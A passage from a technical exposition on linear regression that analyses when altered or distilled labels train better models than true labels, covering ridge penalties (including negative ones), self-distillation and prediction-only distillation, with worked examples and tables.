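The objection fails when the gains differ between directions, even if the labels have no noise. In the two-level example with 100 samples, the best single multiplier for the target trained on true labels is 1.05, which reduces its error only from 0.304 to 0.302. Separate multipliers for the strong and weak coefficients, both chosen with full knowledge of the truth, also give an error of 0.302, while the best labels give 0.225.

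Rescaling helps so little for the same reason that deleting the weak coefficients after training did not help. The strong coefficients already contain spurious parts, and a multiplier scales the genuine and spurious parts by the same factor.

Restricting the learner to the strong features does not solve the problem either, as long as the labels are true. The weak features still contribute to those labels, and the restricted model can treat their contribution only as noise. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give the exact error for Gaussian features. If the k features that the learner keeps are independent of the omitted ones, and the omitted signal is B, the excess error is

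B + k(σ² + B)/(n − k − 1)

With k = 50, n = 100, B = 0.2 and no label noise, this error is 0.404, worse than the 0.304 of the learner with all 500 features. If the labels also omitted the weak signal, the restricted learner would recover the strong coefficients perfectly and have an error of 0.2, lower even than 0.225. The gains derived above give the best labels for the minimum-norm fit on all the features, and a different learner might do better with different labels.

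Ildiz and colleagues also claim that altering the supervisor is equivalent to training and testing on inputs with different covariances, which Mallinar, Zane and colleagues studied in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024). The proof Ildiz and colleagues give does not establish this equivalence, because the minimum-norm solutions in the two problems are computed on different input matrices.

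### Where true labels are best

If the target has no ridge penalty and both sets of labels are equally noisy, there are two cases in which no supervisor can improve on the truth. (A penalty changes both.)

One case where the true labels are optimal is a covariance with equal eigenvalues. Every direction then retains the same fraction of its coefficient, n/p, and Ω is also n/p, so every gain is 1. This holds even when the model retains little of each coefficient. With 500 equal directions and 100 samples, each direction retains 0.2 of its coefficient, as in the tripling example, but Ω is 0.2 instead of 0.04, so spurious coefficients add six times as much error for the same labels. Amplifying the labels would therefore add as much error as it removed.

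For equal eigenvalues there is also an exact argument that needs no approximation. With P the projection onto the span of the training inputs, the noiseless fit differs from the truth by

Pb − β* = P(b − β*) − (I − P)β*

where I is the identity matrix. The first part lies in the span of the training inputs and depends on the supervisor. The second is perpendicular to that span and does not. If every direction has the same variance, the excess error is proportional to the squared length of this difference, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts simply add. Any departure from the truth can then only lengthen the first part. This is true for every set of training inputs, and independent label noise adds the same amount on average whatever the supervisor.

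The argument fails when the eigenvalues are unequal, because the excess error then weights some directions more heavily than others. Two parts that are perpendicular in coefficient space can then interact, and the interaction can reduce the error. Li and Cai prove more generally that, for a linear learner, this interaction vanishes for all true functions and all supervisor errors only if the learner is an orthogonal projection, where orthogonality is defined by how predictions vary together on new inputs.

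True labels can be optimal and still work poorly. Rescaling the features of the two-level example so that all 500 had the same variance would make true labels optimal, but the learner would then spread its 100 samples evenly over every direction, and its excess error would rise from 0.304 to 0.8.

The other case is when there are more samples than features. Least squares then causes no shrinkage, so there is none for the supervisor's mistakes to correct. Ildiz and colleagues prove this in the large-sample limit.

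Sudjianto and Burakov give an exact version for Gaussian features that also allows the noise to differ. Let B_s be the supervisor's own excess error and σ_s² the variance of the noise in its labels. For n > p + 1, the target's excess error is

B_s + σ_s² p/(n − p − 1)

For true labels it is σ² p/(n − p − 1). The supervisor's labels are therefore better exactly when

B_s < p(σ² − σ_s²)/(n − p − 1)

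If the noise is equal, the right-hand side is zero and no inaccurate supervisor can satisfy the condition. If the supervisor's labels are cleaner, it can, but only while n is below

p + 1 + p(σ² − σ_s²)/B_s

With 50 features, true labels with noise variance 1, and a supervisor with noiseless labels and an excess error of 0.1, the supervisor's labels train the better model below 551 samples. At n = 100, true labels give an error of 1.02 and the supervisor's labels give 0.1. At n = 1,000, true labels give 0.053, while the supervisor's still give 0.1 because more data doesn't correct its mistakes. The benefit here comes entirely from cleaner labels, and the supervisor's errors only make the model worse. With fewer samples than features, those errors can themselves improve the model.

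Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar pattern in a classification task with 231,521 credit card complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The models predicted whether a complaint would end in monetary relief. A student trained on a teacher's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while one trained on the actual outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower.

With more samples than features, true labels train a better model than the supervisor's labels do, but a mixture of the two can do better still. Sudjianto and Burakov show that some weight on the supervisor's labels always helps if both labels are available for every input and their noise is independent. With 50 features, 100 samples, noise variance 1 in both sets of labels and a supervisor with an excess error of 0.1, the best mixture puts 48% of the weight on the supervisor's labels. The model trained on it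 has an error of 0.53, compared with 1.02 for true labels alone and 1.12 for the supervisor's alone. Mixing averages out noise, as a second measurement of each outcome would.

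## The effect of a ridge penalty in the target model

The best gains derived so far are for a minimum-norm fit, which shrinks coefficients only because it has few samples. A ridge penalty shrinks them further, so it changes which labels are best. Tuning the penalty can also improve the learner trained on true labels, without any supervisor.

In an appendix, Ildiz and colleagues analyse a target model that minimises

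(1/(2p)) × total squared error + (ρ/2) × sum of squared coefficients

The factor 1/p only sets the units of ρ. A penalty of ρ here has the same effect as a penalty of pρ on the undivided total, so the penalty of 0.75 in the two-feature example would be 0.375 in these units.

### The error formula with a penalty

The penalty enters the error formula only through τ, which now solves

n/p − ρ/τ = (1/p) × sum over i of λ_i/(λ_i + τ)

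Multiplying by p shows that the retained fractions add up to n − pρ/τ, instead of n as they do without a penalty. A positive penalty therefore lowers the fraction retained in every direction. The rest of the formula keeps its form, and Ω is still the sum of the squared retained fractions divided by n.

Theorem 3 of Ildiz and colleagues bounds the formula's error under the same conditions as Theorem 1. The bound holds for all penalties between 0 and M at once, so unlike a guarantee for one fixed penalty, it covers a penalty chosen after looking at the data, which is how analysts usually choose it. The theorem assumes more features than samples, but Han and Xu, whose result it rests on, define the same effective penalty for any positive ρ, even when samples outnumber features.

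### Which results carry over

Ildiz and colleagues are only partly right when they state that their results on the best supervisor and the best masked supervisor apply directly to ridge regression once τ is replaced.

The gain formula still holds with a ridge penalty in the target model, because its derivation minimises the error separately in each direction and does not depend on the sum of the retained fractions. The paper's rule for masked supervisors, which drops feature i from the labels when ζ_i² > 1 − Ω, also still holds. With true labels, a feature's error per unit of signal is ζ_i²/(1 − Ω), and dropping the feature makes it 1.

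The threshold between amplification and shrinkage is still Ω, but Ω is no longer an average of the retained fractions. The paper's corollary also gives Ω as the sum of the squared retained fractions divided by the sum of the retained fractions. This ratio equals Ω only if the retained fractions add up to n. With a positive penalty they add up to less than n, and Ω is smaller than the ratio by a factor of their sum divided by n.

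The strongest direction therefore always has a gain above 1, but the best supervisor may not shrink any direction. In the two-level example with 100 samples, it exaggerates every coefficient once ρ exceeds about 2.1.

The paper's claim that the truth is the best supervisor exactly when all eigenvalues are equal also fails with a penalty. The truth is then optimal only if 1 − ζ_i = Ω in every direction that carries signal. This cannot happen when the eigenvalues are equal and ρ is positive, because each retained fraction equals the ratio in the corollary, which exceeds Ω. The best gain is the same in every direction and above 1, even when samples outnumber features, a case in which no other labels could beat the true ones without a penalty.

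### An example with equal eigenvalues

Let every eigenvalue be 1, with twice as many samples as features (p = n/2) and ρ = 0.3. The equation for τ becomes

2 − 0.3/τ = 1/(1 + τ)

and its solution is τ = 0.25. Each direction retains 0.8 of its coefficient, and Ω = 0.64/2 = 0.32. (The ratio in the corollary would be 0.8, which would wrongly make the best gain 1.) The best gain is

0.8 / (0.64 + (0.32/0.68) × 0.04) = 17/14

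or about 1.21. If the labels have no noise, the error per unit of signal is 0.059 with true labels and 0.029 with the best ones.

The supervisor halves the error only by undoing a penalty that should not have been there. With more samples than features and no noise, ordinary least squares on the true labels recovers β* exactly, with zero error. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the penalty separately for the target trained on true labels.

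With noise, the same penalty can be optimal. For equal eigenvalues, the best ρ is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients. If that sum is 1 and σ² = 0.3, the best ρ is 0.3. The truth-trained target then has an error of 0.200, compared with 0.300 for least squares.

The best labels reduce the error further, to 0.170, even though the penalty is already tuned. As in the tripling example, however, the supervisor amplifies the signal but not the noise. If it multiplied both by 17/14, the error would rise to 0.237. If the true coefficients are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, the tuned ridge fit is the expected value of β* given the training data, so no other way of processing the same noisy labels can have a lower average error.

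A student's penalty can also make up for a fault in its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies a teacher and student that both use ridge regression. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, the student can never outperform the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is too small, a student with fewer features than samples can do better with a moderate penalty of its own, which supplies the shrinkage the teacher lacked. Wu and colleagues likewise credit proper regularization, together with a large number of features, for the student's improvement over the teacher in their setting. Both papers compare the student with its teacher, not with a well-tuned model fit to true labels.

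### Why one penalty cannot suit every direction

Tuning the penalty is a strong alternative partly because it does not require knowing β*. Han and Xu prove that, for most true coefficient vectors, the best penalty is close to the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared coefficients. They also prove that cross-validation, which compares penalties by their error on held-out samples, comes close to the lowest possible prediction error.

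Tuning the ridge penalty can also remove the peak in test error near n = p. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) shows that with a tuned penalty, the error falls steadily as samples are added, provided the true coefficients have the same average size in every direction.

But a single penalty moves all the retained fractions together. In the two-level example with 100 samples and true labels, the error per unit of strong signal is lowest when ρ is about −0.014. The error per unit of weak signal is lowest when ρ is about 1.9, where the model retains almost nothing, so any single value of ρ is a compromise between the two.

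When the strong directions hold 80% of the signal and there is no noise, the best compromise is ρ ≈ −0.003. It only reduces the error from 0.3037 to 0.3028, so the minimum-norm fit is already almost as good as any ridge fit. Training on the best labels with no penalty reduces the error to 0.225.

The penalty τ affects the weak and strong signals together. Altered labels can remove the weak signal from the training data while strengthening the strong one, which no choice of τ can do when the labels are true.

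### When the best penalty is zero or negative

A negative penalty rewards large coefficients. This can help in a model with more features than samples, because the minimum-norm fit already shrinks its coefficients, sometimes too much. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) cites experiments by Kobak and colleagues (2020) in which a negative penalty was best on real data.

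*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) offers a simple explanation. Extra features that contain only noise act like a ridge penalty, so the best explicit penalty is the usual tuned value minus the shrinkage those features already supply, and this difference can be negative.

Wu and Xu give general conditions for more features than samples. Without label noise, the best penalty is

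- negative if the squared true coefficients tend to be larger in stronger directions;
- positive if they tend to be larger in weaker directions;
- zero if they are unrelated to the eigenvalues.

In the third case, the labels have no noise and the coefficients are unrelated to the eigenvalues, so the minimum-norm fit to the true labels already has the best penalty. The best supervisor still improves on this fit whenever the directions with signal do not all have the same eigenvalue. A badly chosen penalty therefore cannot explain the benefit of altered labels in this case.

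Label noise raises the best penalty, because more shrinkage always reduces the error from noise. In the two-level example, the coefficients are slightly larger in the strong directions, so the best penalty is slightly negative without noise and becomes positive once σ² exceeds about 0.023.

The example in which the best supervisor tripled every coefficient is much less impressive when compared with training on true labels with a negative ridge penalty. All the signal in this example is in the strong directions, so a negative penalty should help a great deal. With true labels and ρ at about −0.06, the error falls from 0.667 to 0.41, compared with 0.40 for the tripling supervisor.

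With more features than samples, the ridge objective with a negative penalty has no lower bound, because coefficients can grow without limit in directions that the training inputs do not span. Wu and Xu avoid this by using the closed-form ridge solution, which always lies in the span of the training inputs. The formula works until the penalty is negative enough to cancel the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance.

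Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, require the objective to have a unique minimum, so they allow no negative penalty when features outnumber samples. They study small datasets with a limited set of features, and ask when a learner with a positive penalty should reduce it. In their analysis, reducing the penalty helps when much of the signal lies in weak directions and the loss from shrinkage there outweighs the variance that the reduction adds.

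This seems to contradict Wu and Xu, who find negative penalties useful when the signal favours strong directions, but they also prove that the best total penalty is never negative when samples outnumber features. A negative adjustment in that regime therefore makes sense as a correction to a penalty that was too large.

A negative penalty also imitates the best supervisor poorly, because it amplifies the weakest directions most. The best supervisor for a minimum-norm fit suppresses those directions and amplifies directions of intermediate strength most. With unlimited data, the penalty multiplies the coefficient for eigenvalue λ_i by λ_i/(λ_i + penalty). At a penalty of −0.05, this factor is 1.05 for an eigenvalue of 1 and 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.1.

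### A separate penalty for each direction

If a single penalty is too restrictive, the learner can penalise each direction separately. Wu and Xu replace the sum of squared coefficients with a weighted sum and derive the best weights, assuming that the weighting has the same eigenvectors as the feature covariance.

When the overall strength of the penalty is also tuned, the best weight for each direction is inversely proportional to the squared true coefficient in that direction, whatever the noise level and eigenvalues. If the coefficients are independent normal draws with mean zero and known variances, the weighted fit is the expected value of β* given the training data.

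If the penalty's overall strength goes to zero, the best weights do depend on the noise. The same inverse weights minimise the error from the signal, while weights proportional to the eigenvalues minimise the error from noise. Weighting by the eigenvalues has the same effect as rescaling every feature to the same variance. In the two-level example, this rescaling raised the error without noise to 0.8, but it would cut the error per unit of noise variance from 0.67 to 0.25.

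Weighting the penalty can be far more effective than altering the labels. In the tripling example, the 4,000 weak features carry no signal, so their penalty weights should be infinite. That leaves 50 features and 90 samples, and the learner recovers every coefficient exactly from noiseless true labels. The unweighted learner has an error of 0.40 even with the best labels for it.

The best weighting has a small advantage over the best single penalty when all directions carry signal and the coefficients are of similar size. In the two-level example without noise, the best weighting gives an error of 0.301 and the best single penalty gives 0.303. Removing the weak features from the learner gives 0.404. Wu and Xu prove that, when there is no noise and every direction carries some signal, their best weighted minimum-norm fit outperforms a fit that keeps only the strongest directions.

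A learner rarely knows the squared coefficients. Wu and Xu suggest estimating the covariance from unlabelled inputs, setting each weight to a power of the corresponding eigenvalue, and choosing the exponent by cross-validation. This can help when coefficient size varies systematically with the eigenvalue. Otherwise, the best weights of this kind are all equal, and the method reduces to ordinary ridge regression.

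### Altered labels with a tuned penalty

The table compares these options in the two-level example with 100 samples and a total signal of 1, 80% of which is in the strong directions. Each supervisor's labels have the same noise variance as the true ones, and the last two rows use the single penalty that is best for true labels.

| Labels and penalty | Error, no noise | Error, σ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
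| True labels, no penalty | 0.304 | 0.437 |
| True labels, best single penalty | 0.303 | 0.408 |
| True labels, best weighted penalty | 0.301 | 0.406 |
| Labels without the weak features, single penalty | 0.247 | 0.374 |
| Best labels, single penalty | 0.222 | 0.325 |

Altered labels still help after the target model's ridge penalty is tuned, and they help much more than the tuning does. With noise, the best penalty is about 0.02, and the best gains at that penalty are 1.32 in the strong directions and 0.25 in the weak ones.

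Some of the improvement in the noisy case comes from amplifying the signal while the noise stays the same, as in the equal-eigenvalue example. The masked supervisor's labels contain less signal than the true ones and just as much noise, yet they still reduce the error from 0.408 to 0.374.

The running example of Ildiz and colleagues, with 500 features and 200 samples, shows a similar pattern. Its true coefficients are larger in weak directions, so Wu and Xu's conditions imply that the optimal penalty is positive even without noise. Tuning that penalty lowers the error only from 0.119 to 0.118, and the best weighting lowers it to 0.114. The best labels give an error of 0.083 without any penalty.

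If the true coefficients are independent normal draws with the variances that the weighting assumes, no method that uses only the true labels can have a lower average error than the weighted fit. The best labels achieve a lower error because they are made using β* itself. A weighted penalty requires only the typical size of the coefficients, and a single tuned penalty only the training data.

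## Reshaping labels by self-distillation

Self-distillation alters labels using only the training data, so unlike the best supervisor it does not require knowing β*. The learner fits a ridge regression, mixes its predictions with the original labels, and fits again on the same inputs. If y stands for the original labels and ŷ for the predictions, the new labels are

(1 − ξ)y + ξŷ

The mixing weight ξ can be any real number. At ξ = 0 the labels stay the same, and at ξ = 1 the predictions replace them. A negative ξ moves the labels away from the predictions, and a ξ above 1 gives the original labels a negative weight.

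### What one round does to the fit

The n training inputs have a covariance matrix of their own, and its eigen-directions differ by chance from those of the population. Let s be the variance of the training inputs along one of these sample directions. A linear function of that direction alone would produce a particular pattern across the n labels. The ridge fit reproduces a fraction s/(s + ρ) of whatever the labels contain of that pattern. (Papers on self-distillation divide the total squared error by n instead of p, which changes the units of ρ.) Mixing the predictions into the labels therefore multiplies that content by

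1 − ξ + ξs/(s + ρ) = 1 − ξρ/(s + ρ)

Ridge regression is linear in its labels, so the second fit differs from the first by the same factor. The table shows the fraction of the original labels' content that each fit reproduces when ρ = 1.

| Sample variance s | First fit | Refit, ξ = 1 | Refit, ξ = −1 | Refit, ξ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
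| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Training on the predictions alone shrinks the fit a second time, most strongly in the weak directions. Setting ξ = −1 undoes much of the original shrinkage. At ξ = −2, the refit amplifies directions of intermediate strength, has a gain close to 1 in the strongest and still shrinks the weakest. The ideal supervisor's gains vary in the same way. No single ridge penalty can do this, because a positive penalty shrinks every direction, while a small negative one amplifies every direction. If the first fit is a minimum-norm fit that matches every label, ŷ equals y and self-distillation changes nothing.

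Self-distillation only partly resembles the ideal supervisor, because sample directions differ from population directions. In the two-level example, 100 samples give only 100 sample directions with any variance, and each mixes the 50 strong population directions with the 450 weak ones. The ideal supervisor changes the coefficients before generating labels, whereas self-distillation starts from labels that already combine strong signal, weak signal and noise, and its factor scales all three equally.

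Self-distillation can therefore reduce the error very little in that example, where a tuned ridge penalty already comes within 1% of the lowest average error possible with true labels.

Early theory concentrated on ξ = 1. Mobahi and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated distillation acts like increasingly strong regularization, according to the history in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026). In the table, a second round at ξ = 1 would reduce 0.81 to 0.73 and 0.25 to 0.125. Das and Sanghavi (2023) studied mixtures and found that the best ξ can exceed 1 when the labels are very noisy. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) extended the analysis to several rounds. They found gains when the true coefficients align suitably with the inputs and the learner tunes both the penalty and the weight in every round. Both later papers treat the inputs as fixed,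 so they leave out the part of the error that comes from new inputs.

### Correcting a badly chosen penalty

A small change in ρ changes s/(s + ρ) at the rate −s/(s + ρ)². Self-distillation changes the same fraction by −ξρs/(s + ρ)², so it moves the fit by ξρ times its derivative with respect to the penalty. Let R be the prediction error of the first fit, R′ its slope as ρ increases, and D the mean squared difference, on new inputs, between the first fit and the refit at ξ = 1. The refit's error is then

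R + ξρR′ + ξ²D

The best weight is −ρR′/(2D), and it lowers the error by ρ²R′²/(4D).

The refit therefore improves on the first fit whenever the slope is not zero. If the penalty is too small, the error falls as ρ increases and the best ξ is positive. If the penalty is too large, the best ξ is negative and reverses some of the shrinkage. Dang and colleagues prove this for any training set and any distribution of new inputs, without assuming that the true function is linear. In their experiments on real data, only a narrow range of penalties gave a best weight between 0 and 1, as standard distillation requires.

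The guarantee compares the refit with a ridge fit at the same penalty, and that penalty may be a poor choice. At the best penalty, ρ*, the slope is zero and the two fits have equal error. To beat a tuned ridge fit, self-distillation has to start from another penalty and reduce the error by more than the move away from ρ* increased it.

Whether it can do so near ρ* depends on the curvature R″ of the error there. At a penalty ρ* + h, with h small, the ridge error exceeds its minimum by about R″h²/2, and self-distillation removes about ρ*²R″²h²/(4D). It removes more than the excess if

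D < ρ*²R″/2

Dang and colleagues checked this condition on four real datasets. It held on BlogFeedback and on Air Quality, where conditions changed between the training and test periods, and self-distillation beat ridge regression with the best penalty on both. The condition failed on Communities and Crime and on CIFAR-10 images, where self-distillation only matched the tuned ridge.

When the true coefficients are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, self-distillation cannot beat the tuned ridge on average, but it can sometimes remove nearly all the extra error caused by a bad penalty. Suppose there are five samples per feature, all features have equal variance, and the signal has twice the variance of the noise. With almost no penalty, the first fit's prediction error, including the noise, is 2.7% above that of the tuned ridge. Formulas that Dang and colleagues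 derive for this case imply that the best ξ reduces the gap to 0.01%. With an enormous penalty, the first fit predicts almost zero everywhere and its error is 147% above that of the tuned ridge. The best ξ reduces that gap to 20%.

Choosing ξ requires estimates of R, of the corresponding error at ξ = 1, and of the average product of the two fits' errors. Dang and colleagues obtain all three from the training residuals. Because each fit has adapted to the labels it is predicting, its residuals are too small, so they divide them by 1 − d/n, where d is that fit's effective number of parameters. For the first fit, d is the sum of s/(s + ρ) over the sample directions, and for the refit at ξ = 1 it is the sum of the squares of those fractions. The estimated weight converges to the best one as n and p grow in proportion, and it requires no held-out data or search over values of ξ.

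The same correction also estimates the ridge error at any penalty, so a learner that can choose ξ this way can also tune ρ. Dang and colleagues argue that correcting a fixed penalty is worthwhile because the best one is often hard to find, since the cross-validation error may have more than one local minimum as the penalty varies. This gives self-distillation a practical advantage over a badly tuned ridge, but does not make it more accurate than a well-tuned one.

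Further rounds at the same penalty never raise the error if each uses its best weight, because ξ = 0 keeps the previous labels and so reproduces the previous fit. This isn't guaranteed if every round mixes the newest predictions with the original labels instead of the latest mixture, because there may then be no weight that reproduces the previous fit.

### When self-distillation beats every ridge penalty

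Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) make a stronger claim in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*. A spectral shrinkage estimator reproduces a fraction of the labels' content in each sample direction, and that fraction can be any function of s. The class includes ridge regression, every self-distilled ridge fit, and gradient descent that stops early. The minimum-norm fit and principal components regression, which keeps only the strongest sample directions, behave like limits of such estimators.

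Their main theorem concerns a spiked covariance, in which all directions have the same variance except for k "spikes" with larger, distinct variances. The numbers of samples and features grow in proportion. Each spike must carry a fixed share of the sum of squared coefficients, and the remaining directions must carry some as well. Under these conditions, k rounds of self-distillation with suitable penalties and weights achieve the lowest limiting error in the class, and fewer rounds cannot. The k + 1 ridge fits all have different penalties, exactly k of which are negative.

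A case with one spike shows why. There are three features per sample, with a variance of 4 in the strong direction and 1 in all the others. The total signal is 1, with 84% of it in the strong direction, and the noise variance is 0.093. Apart from the variance of 4, these settings are rescaled from a figure by Lecoiu and colleagues. Their formulas give the following rule for the best fit.

| Sample variance s | Fraction of the labels' content reproduced |
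|---|---|
| 0.54, the smallest above zero | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.07 |
| 7.46, the top of the main group | 1.41 |
| 8, the direction closest to the spike | 1.48 |

The best single ridge penalty in this example is almost exactly zero, which would put 1.00 in every row. Its excess error is 0.295, while the best rule's is 0.248, or 16% lower. The best rule amplifies the strong sample directions to make up for the shrinkage caused by a limited sample, and it dampens the weak ones, where the labels contain relatively more noise.

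One round of self-distillation produces this rule from a first fit with a penalty of −12.5, a mixing weight ξ of about −0.25 and a second fit with a penalty of 1.10. The first fit is useless as a predictor. Its penalty is larger in magnitude than every sample variance s, so its predictions have the wrong sign in every direction, and they are largest where s is closest to 12.5. Because ξ is negative, mixing subtracts these predictions and so amplifies the labels, by a factor of 1.69 at s = 8 but only 1.26 in the weakest direction. The second penalty then shrinks the weak directions. As in the example where the best supervisor tripled every coefficient, a very inaccurate source of labels trains a better model than the true labels do.

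Lecoiu and colleagues compare their optimum with ridge regression at its best penalty, a demanding baseline. They compute the limiting excess error in four settings, varying the strength of one spike. The table gives the largest reduction in each setting.

| Spikes | Features per sample | Largest reduction relative to tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44.55% |
| 2 | 7 | 29.53% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12.31% |
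| 1 | 0.5 | 3.78% |

These reductions assume penalties and weights calculated from the true spikes, the true coefficients' alignment with them, and the noise level. In a simulation with 700 samples and 1,400 features, self-distillation with penalties and weights calculated this way also had a lower error than tuned ridge at every spike strength tried. However, tuned ridge is not always a strong baseline in this setting, since principal components regression with a single component also beat it once the spike exceeded the common variance by about nine times.

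A learner without that knowledge can use one positive penalty throughout and tune only the weights. With a spiked covariance, no finite number of such rounds reaches the optimum. But Lecoiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the error approaches the lowest possible for continuous shrinkage rules, even for a general covariance whose eigenvalues stay between fixed positive limits. This is because k rounds at the same penalty multiply the ridge fit by a polynomial of degree k in s/(s + ρ), and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval.

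They choose the polynomial's coefficients by minimising a corrected training error similar to that of Dang and colleagues. At a fixed penalty, this is a convex quadratic problem. If the number of rounds grows slowly with the sample size, for example logarithmically, the resulting error is asymptotically no worse than the optimum. This guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't show how much of a 16% or 44% advantage would remain at a given sample size.

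The advantage also depends on where the signal lies. A spike that carries a fixed share of the squared coefficients has a far larger coefficient than any of the thousands of other directions. If the coefficients were all of similar size, the spike's share would vanish as p grew and the best rule would reduce to ridge regression. Lecoiu and colleagues recover ridge regression exactly when there are no spikes. This explains why the possible gain is less than 1% in the two-level example, where the coefficients are of similar size, but 16% in the one-spike example.

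Methods outside the class of spectral rules can do better than the best rule within it. In the one-spike example, a learner that knew the strong direction could leave it unpenalised and use a tuned penalty for the rest. Its excess error would be 0.131, about half that of the best spectral rule. Wu and Xu studied this approach of penalising each direction separately. It requires information about the population covariance, which the labelled sample alone provides only roughly.

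Lecoiu and colleagues point out that the best spectral rule can also be obtained without retraining, as a weighted sum of k + 1 ordinary ridge fits to the original labels. They leave open whether the self-distilled form has any advantage over fitting such a combination directly.

### Distilling from predictions alone

Unlabelled inputs can supply the missing information about the covariance. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) consider a learner that can query a ridge model trained on m labelled samples but no longer has those samples. The learner uses this model, the supervisor, to label n fresh inputs, fits a second ridge regression to those labels, and combines the two models' predictions with weights 1 − ξ and ξ.

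With unlimited fresh inputs, the second fit multiplies the supervisor's coefficient in each population direction by λ_i/(λ_i + ρ), where ρ is now the second fit's penalty. The combination multiplies it by

1 − ξρ/(λ_i + ρ)

This is the earlier factor with the population eigenvalue λ_i in place of the sample variance s. With fresh inputs, the learner can therefore reshape population directions, as the ideal supervisor does, but it can only rescale coefficients that the supervisor has already estimated.

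In the one-spike example, the minimum-norm fit has an excess error of 0.295. When it is the supervisor, the best multipliers are 1.5 for the strong coefficient and 0.37 for all the others, and a penalty of about −2.3 with ξ = 0.36 produces both. These multipliers reduce the excess error to 0.143, compared with 0.248 for the best possible spectral rule on the original data. Rescaling works here because the spurious part of a single strong coefficient is negligible in a large sample. In the two-level example, where 50 strong coefficients all contained spurious parts, separate multipliers barely helped.

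A simulation by Dang and colleagues shows the same reversal. With 400 features, 200 labelled samples and 4,000 fresh inputs, prediction-only distillation beat the best self-distillation on the original inputs when the covariance had one spike, but did worse when all features had equal variance, because there was no structure to learn from the fresh inputs. For equal variances, Dang and colleagues prove in their earlier paper that reusing the original inputs is at least as good as using fresh ones when there are only as many fresh inputs as labelled samples and both fits use the same penalty.

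The general theorem compares the best combination with the supplied supervisor. It assumes that m, n and p grow in proportion and that the fresh inputs' covariance has the same eigenvectors as the original one. Under these assumptions, Dang and colleagues show that the best combination strictly improves on the supervisor for all but finitely many values of the second penalty, unless the supervisor's own penalty belongs to a finite set of exceptions. With equal variances, the only exception is the optimal ridge penalty, so self-distillation doesn't improve a supervisor already tuned to that penalty.

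With unequal variances, even a tuned supervisor can usually improve. If the fresh artificial inputs are drawn at random with equal variance in every direction, the tuned supervisor fails to improve only if two different weighted averages of the squared true coefficients are equal, which would be a coincidence in most problems. Because these inputs have no strong or weak directions, the combination on average multiplies all of the supervisor's coefficients by the same factor, and the improvement comes from correcting their overall size.

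With equal variances and the same fixed penalty for both fits, Dang and colleagues find that the error is not monotone in the number of fresh inputs n, even when the learner uses the best ξ for each n.

The learner also cannot find the best ξ from the supervisor's predictions alone. The best ξ would be 0 if the true function were exactly the supervisor's and 1 if it were the second fit's, but the learner would see the same inputs and predictions in both cases. Dang and colleagues therefore estimate ξ from a small set of labelled examples that neither model has trained on. Because they estimate only one number, this set need not grow with the number of features.

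Those extra labels complicate the comparison with a tuned ridge, since someone with the original data could add them to the training set. In one image-classification experiment, the supervisor trained on 1,500 labelled examples and the calibration set contained another 500, a third as many.

Dang and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, after corrupting 20% of the training labels. They trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network at eight different penalties, three of which are shown here.

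| Penalty | Supervisor's accuracy | Model trained on its predictions | Combination | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.0% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 57.7% | 47.3% | 59.0% | −17.8 |
| 1 | 35.9% | 2.3% | 43.1% | −20.0 |

The supervisor was most accurate with a penalty of 0.1, and the combination still improved on it by 1.3 percentage points. The model trained on the supervisor's predictions was ten points worse than the supervisor, yet giving that model a large negative weight in the combination produced the best classifier in the experiment. At a penalty of 1, the estimated weight was −20, the lower end of the range searched (−20 to 20), so a more negative weight might have done better.

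## Choosing imperfect supervisors and testing them on neural networks

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how good a model it will train, even though people usually choose supervisors by accuracy. The table compares five supervisors in the two-level example with 100 samples, no label noise and 80% of the signal in the strong directions.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's excess error | Target model's excess error |
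|---|---|---|
| The true function | 0 | 0.304 |
| Strong coefficients 20% too small | 0.032 | 0.368 |
| Strong coefficients 20% too large | 0.032 | 0.282 |
| Best gains | 0.142 | 0.225 |
| Weak features left out | 0.200 | 0.253 |

A supervisor that overstates the strong coefficients by 20% has the same error as one that understates them by 20%, but the first trains a better model than the true labels do, while the second trains a worse one. The supervisor that ignores the weak features has six times the error of either, yet it trains a better model than both of them.

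### Inherited and filtered errors

Li and Cai derive the quantity that should replace accuracy. Their result covers any learner whose output is linear in its labels, such as ridge regression or gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at a fixed time, and it allows several supervisors at once. Each supervisor outputs the true function f plus its own error. The training labels are a weighted average of these outputs, with weights that add up to 1, so they equal f + e, where e is the same weighted average of the errors.

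Write Tg for the model that the learner produces from labels g. Because the learner is linear, labels f + e produce the model Tf + Te, and the gap between this model and the truth is Te − (f − Tf). Squaring the gap gives

target's excess error = ‖f − Tf‖² + ‖Te‖² − 2⟨Te, f − Tf⟩

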